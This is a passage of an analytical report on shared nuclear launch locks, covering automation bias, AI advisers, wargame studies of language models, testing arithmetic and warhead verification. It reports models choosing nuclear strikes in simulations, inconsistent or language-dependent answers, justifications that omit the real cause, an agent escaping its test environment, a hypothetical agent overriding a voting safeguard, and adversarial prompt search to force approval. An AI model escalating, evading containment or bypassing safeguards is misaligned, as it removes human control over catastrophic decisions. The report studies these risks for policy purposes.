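Tao gives reasons why the bias might be weaker or stronger in reality. Leaders would surely think harder than survey participants about killing millions of people, and may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. But they would also be under far more stress, and their staff might have seen the system work well for years rather than in four short exercises. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.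 People could therefore find it harder to doubt an excellent warning system when it fails.

People sometimes ignore AI advice. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes experiments in which AI advice made no detectable difference, apparently because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. But a head of government can't see an approaching missile and knows about it only through sensors, software and other people.

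### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

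The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later made a similar point about the American side, saying that the batteries operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn describe both shootdowns as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the usual practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

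The Tornado's crew died even though a person could have stopped the launch. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming at them, as a leader would after a warning of nuclear attack, and their main evidence was the machine's classification. A head of government would have more time and more advisers, but those advisers might not help much if they were all looking at the same classification.

### Several approvals based on one assessment

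A shared error can undo the benefit of extra voters, as the earlier voting arithmetic showed. Tao's results can roughly illustrate how an AI adviser could cause such an error.

Suppose five governments vote on an unjustified launch and three approvals are enough. Each government approves with probability 0.088 if its AI gives no advice, and 0.314 if a trusted AI wrongly recommends a launch. These rates come from Tao's participants, and real governments would differ. Apart from the AI's influence, the votes are independent.

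| Governments whose AI wrongly recommends a launch | Chance that at least three of five approve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| One | 1.5% |
| All five | 18% |

Wrong advice raises each government's chance of approving by a factor of less than four, but if all five governments receive it, the chance that a majority approves rises by a factor of about thirty. If only one government's AI makes the mistake, the other four governments still provide most of their protection.

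Five governments could unknowingly rely on the same assessment if they buy different products built on the same underlying model, or if one country's AI is given a summary that another country's AI wrote. Tao also gave the five crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without an AI assessment, neither launched in the final crisis. After a series of reliable assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old and newer ones may behave differently, but the result supports Tao's advice to run such systems side by side, train them differently and never feed one's output into another. For similar reasons, no government should see another's vote before casting its own.

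### When approval is only nominal

*Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) warns that a person who formally approves a recommendation at the end of the process may have only nominal control if an AI system determines what information they see, frames their options or shortens their time to think. The report records a range of views rather than a consensus. It came from a July 2026 meeting of 20 specialists organised by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work to reduce nuclear dangers.

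Suppose a partner's prime minister receives a request to approve a launch. The screen shows a 96 per cent probability of attack, offers a choice between a small strike and a large one, and closes the vote in four minutes. Everything on the screen is accurate, but the 96 per cent comes from one model's reading of satellite data, the doubtful radar report is on another page, and the list of options omits waiting for explosions. The prime minister can still refuse, but would first have to find the radar report and think of waiting before the vote closes.

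Human approval can be nominal even without AI. An American president already chooses from a book of prepared strikes, perhaps in less than ten minutes. AI could add a persuasive recommendation. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, argue that leaders may mistake fluent text from a language model for careful and even ethical judgement, and so feel able to give up responsibility for going to war. Their view that such models only imitate judgement is debatable, but their worry doesn't depend on it, because advice that is well written and usually right is hard to reject whether or not the model exercises judgement.

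Under Pugwash's conditions for meaningful control, decision-makers must understand the systems they use, be able to challenge the results, have independent assessments, and keep the authority and time to reject a recommendation. Su and colleagues found that states have not agreed on a definition of human control or on which actions in the nuclear chain it should cover. The members of a shared system would therefore have to write their own definition, and they could reasonably start from Pugwash's conditions.

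### Remedies and their cost in time

#### Separate national assessments

No experiment has tested whether governments with their own analysts and software share fewer mistakes, so the case for this remedy rests mainly on the arithmetic. It would be expensive but would add little delay in a crisis, because the analysts could work in parallel. If they disagreed, partners might need several minutes to find out why, but a disagreement about whether an attack is under way is a good reason to wait.

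#### Stated uncertainty

In another of Skitka's imaginary cases, 70 students had to choose which of an aircraft's two engines to shut down when the computer and the gauges disagreed about which was failing. Each time, the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions in a simulator mostly do so because they failed to check the other instruments, rather than because they checked and dismissed them.

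The West Point experiment supports the same conclusion, at least for people with military training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but in only 4.6 per cent when the testing was still going on. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

A reliability figure takes seconds to read, but without data from real nuclear attacks, it would be partly a guess. A made-up percentage could do more harm than admitting that the reliability is unknown.

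The benefits of having the AI explain its reasoning are less certain. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced distrust of the AI, which helps only if the AI deserved more trust. An explanation can also leave out the real reason. In five of the nine runs in which GPT-3.5 launched after the misleading advice, its justification did not mention the advice.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

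Voters who write down their judgement before seeing the machine's advice should find it easier to notice when the advice is changing their minds. This is no guarantee, because everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice and many still switched. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

A head of government who had to study the evidence alone before hearing the machine's view could use up several of the few minutes available. Instead, one team of analysts in each capital could record its judgement from the sensor readings while the software was still running, and the leader would then see both results together. This would add almost no delay, and the record would show afterwards whether the human judgement had been independent.

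#### Training

The strongest result in Tao's thesis is that seeing the AI fail badly once beforehand removed almost all of its influence on launches. Exercises for leaders and their staff could include such failures. But Tao's final crisis tested only wrong advice, so it can't show whether the same people would also have ignored a correct warning.

Skitka's results were more modest. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. Telling students to check the aid's instructions had no clear effect, and displaying "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly warn that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of over-reliance. An "Are you sure?" button on a launch request would therefore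 add almost no protection.

Training is done before a crisis, so it takes no time during one, but the people who vote have to attend it. Heads of government change often, are busy, and may send a deputy to an exercise that rehearses a decision they would have to make themselves.

#### More time

Longer deadlines would make the other remedies easier to use. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and a less complete picture, so the study can't separate the two effects, but a nuclear warning would involve both.

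Faster AI analysis might create some of this extra time, but Pugwash notes that people may have to spend it checking the AI's output. Delaying the vote is a more dependable way to gain time, although even a fifteen-minute delay would usually rule out launch on warning.

### When the machine is right and the people are wrong

People also panic, see what they expect to see and cling to their first idea. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case where misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear states close to catastrophe. Keeping the machine away from decision-makers would not remove these problems.

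Following a machine's output might have prevented the deaths of 290 people in 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Even in Skitka's first experiment, the students with an unreliable aid performed better overall than those with no aid.

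Better average performance is less reassuring when one kind of error is so much worse than the others. An AI aid that prevented ten routine errors but caused one wrongful launch would do far more harm than good. The designers might therefore let the AI give only reasons to wait, such as a match with an earlier false alarm, and never recommend firing. Its advice could then calm a frightened leader without pushing a hesitant leader to launch.

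If the AI could only advise waiting, voters would come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the launch was justified. Students in Skitka's research missed about 40 per cent of the events that their automated aid did not flag, and neither training nor a second person reduced these errors. For every launch request, the AI would need to list what it had checked and what it could not check, and someone in each capital would have to investigate the unchecked items before the vote.

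## Testing the AI before it is given a role

Governments would want to know how often an AI fails before letting it advise on a launch, refuse one or certify that an attack has happened. Most public evidence on language models comes from simulated crises in which the models play national leaders or advise them. Nobody seems to have tested a model at refusing launches or certifying attacks, so the evidence applies to those two roles only indirectly.

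### Nuclear use in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, ten times in each of three scenarios. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but with eight countries acting every day, that came to an average of 1.2 attacks per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time.

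Those models are long out of date, but Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey that covers their 14,400 simulations, reports that stronger reasoning often increased the risk.

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent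 of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Eight of the actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly.

The rules encouraged this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. A nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, but could never become milder. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and points out that they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. The critique also objects that the published rates include the accidents, as if the models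 had chosen them.

The rules of a game can also shift such results. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models fought each other in a strategy game whose early rules made conventional victory difficult. All 18 matches under those rules ended in a nuclear victory, compared with 78 per cent of the 36 matches under later rules.

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other tests, so its choices can be compared under different rules. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move in a game against a country with no nuclear weapons, where launching guaranteed victory. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and nothing to win. The questions were based on 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that might escalate. The test varied the country and the wording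 and collected about 380,000 answers.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play a long crisis against another nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move, with a launch certain to win | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
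| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one in a question. Even so, nobody could have predicted the other rows from any one of them, let alone the model's behavior in a real crisis. The deadline effect matters most for a shared system, because a vote on a launch during an attack would always have a deadline. However, Payne's deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

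A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. All nine models answered the game version. So a model could do well in exercises and then decline to answer in a real emergency. If it held a veto, the designers would have to decide whether declining to answer counted as a veto.

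Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models show how models behave but reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict wars, but they can still be used to test a model. Panda and Reddie also suggest why the models escalate. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts would pick up the same slant. The explanation is plausible, but the cause is unknown according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a study in which AI players acted out a border dispute between two nuclear powers.

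In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He was more concerned about models that armed forces already use to advise human strategists.

### Comparison with human experts

None of the tests in the table had human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with AI models. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and causes casualties in a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game.

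GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let the AI weapon select targets more often than the experts did. But all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect.

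The models were poor at simulating disagreement. When the researchers asked them to simulate a team's discussion, the imaginary players kept up what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". It made no significant difference whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government that wanted an AI whose official role was to argue against a launch could not assume that these models would do it well. The game offered no nuclear options, so there is still no direct comparison of how readily experts and models would use nuclear weapons.

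### Different answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others.

If a model with a veto gave different answers to the same request, the owner of the weapons could keep asking until it approved a launch. Suppose the model approves an unjustified launch one time in ten, independently each time. The chance of at least one approval in ten requests is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A rule that only the first answer counts would help, but the owner could reword the request and present it as a new one.

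Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on what an AI decides. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch. It launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese or French. Telling it to write all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in every language. Members of a multinational system would probably consult the AI in their own languages, and might get different advice from the same model on the same evidence.

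An AI might also give countries different advice because of who they are. In the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians, to save 1,000 civilians on its own side. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The samples are small and Fitoussi did the test partly for fun, but no government would want an arbiter that valued its citizens less than another member's. Opus 5.5, from the same family of models,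 did not show this pattern, so partners would have to test the exact model they planned to use and retest it after every update.

### How many trials would be enough

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n of about three million. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the failure rate.

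A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure allowed. If the developers retrained the model to correct the fault, testing would have to start over because the retrained model would be a different one.

A limit of one in a million is reasonable for a system that can release nuclear weapons, since American designers require the same of a warhead in a serious accident. Other roles could have looser limits. The limits in this table are illustrative.

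| What the AI may do | Failure to rule out | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a launch | Blocks a justified launch | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Advise voters who have other evidence | Recommends an unjustified launch | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Certify an attack and free the weapons | Does so when there was no attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

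The existing tests fall far short of the last row. Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out war in Payne's tournament, but it played only 14 times, counting its game against itself as two. A model that started such a war in 19 per cent of its games would still have a 5 per cent chance of starting none in 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, but its thousands of answers were all to variations on 76 escalation scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the result rules out only failure rates above about 4 per cent.

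Running a model three million times is affordable, but writing three million different and realistic crises is much harder. That is nearly 20,000 times as many scenarios as the benchmark contains. An AI could write them, but it might overlook the same possibilities as the model under test. Nobody could check how realistic the scenarios were, because of the same lack of real attack data that limits warning software.

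Matlin (2026) similarly concludes in *Position* that wargames can expose failures but cannot serve as a safety case, an auditable argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* states more bluntly that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically. Even Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the benchmark the company built with Jensen's team, opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

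#### An opponent who searches for failures

The calculation also assumes that real requests will resemble the test requests, but an opponent would try to make them different. Suppose that one in every billion possible requests contains a form of words that makes the model approve an unjustified launch. A test of three million random requests would have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. But an owner who found those words could use them whenever it liked, and the model would then fail close to 100 per cent of the time.

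Testers can and should hire people to search for such failures. Finding one would prove that the AI can fail in this way, but finding none would show only that those people did not succeed in the time they had. The owner of the weapons might have years to search, as well as a national laboratory and its own copy of the model.

This also weakens the case for the looser limit on refusals. An enemy trying to prevent retaliation would search for false evidence that made the model refuse, and 299 trials without a failure would be little help in estimating the enemy's chances of finding it.

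#### What testers can know about a short program

A program that only counts votes is much easier to check. Suppose the rule requires consent from the owner and any two of the other four members. Each of the five can consent, refuse or stay silent, which gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. If silence counts as refusal, the lock should open for only 33 of them. A tester can run all 243 in less than a second, leaving no untested combination for an opponent to find. By contrast, a message of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 could take 10³⁰⁰ forms.

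The part of the program that checks whether each vote is genuine has too many possible inputs to list. But engineers can prove mathematically that it accepts a vote only when the vote's code is correct, and a computer can check every step of the proof. Nobody knows how to write a comparable proof that a language model will recognise an unjustified launch, partly because nobody can define an unjustified launch precisely enough.

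A proof of this kind covers only the program as written, so it would not reveal a faulty chip, a stolen code or a badly drafted voting rule. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the program in the lock is the one the engineers checked. These problems are difficult, but a lock that used a language model would have all of them too.

### AI agents in 2026

Some evidence of how models behave outside simulated crises comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside systems. The commentary cites the breach as a reason not to rely on assurances about how a model will behave, and to put several layers of barriers between AI tools and anything outside their authorised role. It does not treat the breach as evidence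 that an AI could get into nuclear command systems.

That agent had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but an agent that exceeded its authorised role would be far more dangerous in a launch system. An agent ordered to keep the voting system available might treat a safeguard that was delaying a vote as a fault to repair.

The breach also shows that testing can be risky. Partners would need to test any agent meant for a launch system on equipment with no connection to the real weapons, which would make the test less realistic. A program that only counts votes avoids this problem because it cannot plan a way around a barrier.

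### Fail-safe reviews

Tests of a model on its own cannot show how it will affect the sensors, people and procedures around it. Governments can examine the whole system through a fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines this as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021. No other nuclear state appears to have announced one.

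The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear state to hold such reviews and to include AI in them. It is concerned that reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they could in earlier reviews, that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It also wants governments to look beyond the launch system itself, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, where it can influence a leader's view of a crisis.

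The Rome Declaration of July 2026 also called for fail-safe reviews to protect nuclear forces from unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. The same European Leadership Network commentary proposes that reviewers ask whether existing safeguards still work once AI is present, whether someone could corrupt the AI's data or output, who is responsible for each step, and whether people can interrupt or override the AI. A fixed program in a lock could probably pass on all four questions, but for a language model, corruption of its data or output would be the hardest problem to rule out.

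Past reviews checked whether weapons were safe from accidents and from people without authority. A review of a shared system would also have to check whether the owner's own government could bypass the lock. A panel appointed by that government would probably not reassure the other members, so each partner would need its own experts on the panel, with access to the model, its test results and the records of its past advice. The owner would object that this exposed its secrets, which is another reason to keep the AI out of the lock and limit it to advice. Partners could then suspend the AI whenever a review found a problem, and the lock would still count votes.

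## Verifying that every party keeps to the arrangement

A shared lock prevents unilateral launch only if every weapon has one and the owner cannot bypass it. The partners would be unwise to trust the owner on this without evidence for each claim in the table below, but no available method fully proves any of these claims.

| What the owner must show | Best available method | What would remain unproved |
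|---|---|---|
| Each declared weapon is real | Comparing it with a known warhead, using equipment that hides the readings | That the known warhead was genuine |
| Each weapon carries a working lock | Installing the lock jointly, sealing it and testing a random sample | That no wiring inside the warhead bypasses the lock |
| There are no hidden weapons | Satellites, intelligence, production records and visits to suspect sites | That a small reserve does not exist |
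| The software is the agreed version | Building it separately in each country and comparing the installed copies | That it behaves as expected with the owner's hardware, settings and data |
| There is no second launch channel | Putting the lock inside the warhead, so that another channel would be useless | That the owner has not copied its partners' codes |

Past treaties help only a little, because they mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are big enough for satellites to see. Researchers have worked for decades on ways to identify warheads, but no treaty has used any of them yet, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

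### Proving that a warhead is real

Under New START, inspectors counted the covered objects on top of a missile and assumed that each was a warhead. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi explain in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that this was safe because a country gained nothing by passing off an empty casing as a warhead. When warheads must be dismantled, however, a country can keep a real one by dismantling a dummy. Shared locks would create the same temptation from the first day, because the owner could fit them to dummies, show those to the inspectors and keep the real warheads unlocked.

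Inspectors cannot look inside a warhead, because American secrecy rules forbid any measurement that would reveal its weight, dimensions or quantities of material, and Russia's rules appear to be similar. A detector a few metres away can pick up radiation from the warhead's plutonium or enriched uranium, but detailed readings could also reveal the design. Showing such readings to partners without nuclear weapons might also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

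One solution is an information barrier. The equipment takes the full measurement, a computer analyses it inside a closed box, and the inspectors see only a green or red light.

The computer could check attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed such a system for plutonium between 1996 and 2002. Attributes reveal little about the design, but they are fairly easy to fake. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that an owner who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. If two kilograms of plutonium were enough to pass, the owner could present two kilograms in a can and keep the rest.

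The computer could instead compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a reference warhead of the same type. This method is harder to fool, but someone first has to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors might choose one from a missile on active duty, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies.

Whichever measurement the two sides choose, the owner must be sure that the box reveals no secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its green light is accurate. The owner will probably store the box between inspections and could tamper with it then.

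#### The zero-knowledge method

Glaser and his colleagues looked for a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their 2012 paper illustrates the idea with marbles.

Suppose Alice has two bags of 37 marbles and wants to convince Bob that the bags match without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If these buckets already held 212 marbles each, Bob now counts 249 in each. He knows that the bags match, but he can't tell how many of the 249 marbles came from a bag.

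If Alice's bags actually held 37 and 30, she would have to rig one pair of buckets to hide the difference, for example with 212 marbles in one and 219 in the other. Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) applied this idea to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, using neutrons instead of marbles. A neutron beam passes through the warhead and forms an image on an array of detectors, as in an X-ray. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.

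Suppose one detector would register 1,000 counts with nothing in the way and 400 through a genuine warhead. The warhead's owner preloads the detector with 600 counts. After the test it reads about 1,000, the same as an empty detector with no warhead in the way. Every other detector also reads about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets through 500 neutrons instead of 400, the detector reads about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (its square root), so chance would rarely explain a difference of 100.

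The owner could try to cheat by preloading the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which preloaded array to use with the reference warhead and which with the warhead under test. A cheating owner has a one-in-two chance of getting the match it needs, and that chance halves with each further round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

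*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method with a real neutron beam, using patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics for either side to hack. The test confirmed a match when a pattern was identical to the reference, and could distinguish patterns that differed significantly from it.

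Philippe and his colleagues also calculated an owner's chance of getting away with presenting nine fakes and one genuine reference. The inspectors' random choice suits the owner one time in ten. In the other nine cases, they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the test fails to detect the mismatch. The owner's total chance is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. They thought this might be low enough to deter cheating, but it seems too high for a shared lock, because success would leave the owner with nine weapons that it could fire alone. A second, independent test with fresh preloads would reduce the chance to about 4 per cent.

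*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* also proposes protecting the measurement with a physical scrambling process that needs no electronics or software. All these methods are promising, but a test on metal cubes is very different from an inspection of real warheads. In 2021, Acton and colleagues considered warhead-checking technology "far from ripe" for a treaty, partly because Russia and the United States would have to develop and test the equipment together before either would trust it.

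#### Rehearsals by many countries

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has rehearsed such inspections since the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched it in 2014. It had 30 member countries plus the European Union by its tenth anniversary, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024). Its members have worked through the case of an imaginary state, Ipinodvia, that cuts its arsenal from 500 nuclear warheads to zero. France and Germany ran practical exercises at a German research centre in 2019 and 2022. In the first, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, teams playing hosts and inspectors trained for two days, then spent three days carrying out the procedures with real monitoring equipment and substitute radioactive material.

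The partnership concluded that inspectors from several countries should be able to monitor the dismantling of warheads without learning how to build one, which is encouraging for a shared system that includes non-nuclear members. However, Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that China and Russia only observed the partnership's first phase and did not join the second. The countries whose weapons would be hardest to inspect have therefore taken little part in its work.

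#### Checking that the lock works

A genuine warhead could still have a lock that does nothing. If the reference warhead had the agreed lock, a neutron image might show that another warhead had none, but it could not show whether someone had reprogrammed a chip inside the lock. The partners would do better to help install each lock, enter their own parts of the code and seal the lock. Later they could choose weapons at random, check that each lock stays shut with a wrong code and opens with the right one, and then change the code.

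Even so, none of these tests for recognising warheads would detect a hidden wire that bypasses the lock. This may be the largest gap in the scheme. Inspectors could rule out such a wire only by examining the inside of the warhead, which the secrecy rules forbid.

### Counting declared weapons and finding hidden ones

Since inspectors may not look at the warheads, Acton and his colleagues propose counting their containers. Each side would declare every storage site, room and container, give each container a unique number, and report changes every ten days. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, choose some rooms and read the numbers. The partners in a shared system would also have to test what was inside the containers. Testing every weapon would be slow and disruptive, so they would probably test only a sample.

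Suppose an owner declares 100 containers and five of them hold dummies. The inspectors open 20 at random. The chance that the first container is genuine is 95 in 100. If it is, the chance for the next is 94 in 99, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 0.32 chance that every opened container is genuine, so the inspectors have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

| False containers among 100 | Chance of finding at least one by opening 20 | Containers to open for a 95 per cent chance |
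|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95 |
| 5 | 68% | 45 |
| 10 | 90% | 25 |

Sampling is good at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at detecting a single false container. A second random sample of 20 would raise the chance of finding at least one of the five dummies from 68 to 90 per cent, provided the owner left them in place. These figures assume that the test always recognises a dummy and that the owner cannot move containers after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen.

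Inspectors cannot detect warheads at undeclared sites by sampling declared ones. If the owner kept five more warheads in an undeclared tunnel, the inspectors could open all 100 declared containers and find nothing wrong.

#### A sealed record for each warhead

Cryptography could make a false declaration harder to maintain. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Neil Perry, 2025) describes a "Warhead Passport" that tracks each declared warhead through its life. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, the owner's database sends the other side a cryptographic commitment, which hides the new record but prevents the owner from changing it later. Each commitment is linked to the previous one and comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty, for example that the warhead went only to a permitted site.

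The other side can later ask the owner to open some of the envelopes, then compare their contents with satellite images. An owner who had invented a record would have to keep the whole account consistent for years. The system combines American and Russian cryptographic standards so that it stays secure if either fails. Its developers showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

A false entry in the database would still produce a valid envelope. Perry argues that governments have good reasons to keep these databases accurate, since losing track of a warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose a fake record. This argument is convincing for weapons that the armed forces handle every day, but a warhead that the owner never entered in the database would have no passport.

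#### Small reserves

Acton and his colleagues were not very worried about hidden warheads. Under the treaty they proposed, Russia and the United States would each keep a few thousand warheads, so only a secret stock of hundreds would matter militarily. Satellites would probably detect the guards, vehicles and buildings that such a stock needed. The researchers therefore saw no need for inspections of undeclared sites.

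That reasoning doesn't apply to a shared lock, because a few dozen unlocked warheads would be enough for a unilateral launch. Mayhew and colleagues similarly argue that under complete disarmament, even one or two undetected warheads could have strategic consequences. A shared system would have this problem even while its members still had large arsenals, because no unlocked weapons would be allowed from the start.

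South Africa is the best precedent for such a thorough search. After it dismantled its nuclear weapons programme, it gave IAEA inspectors access "any time, anywhere", which let them reconstruct the programme's history and check that nothing was missing. By then South Africa had few secrets left to protect, but a state that kept its weapons would be far less open. The United States took five years, from 1998 to 2003, to negotiate access to Russian warhead storage sites, even though it was helping to improve their security, and its inspectors still had to stop at the fence.

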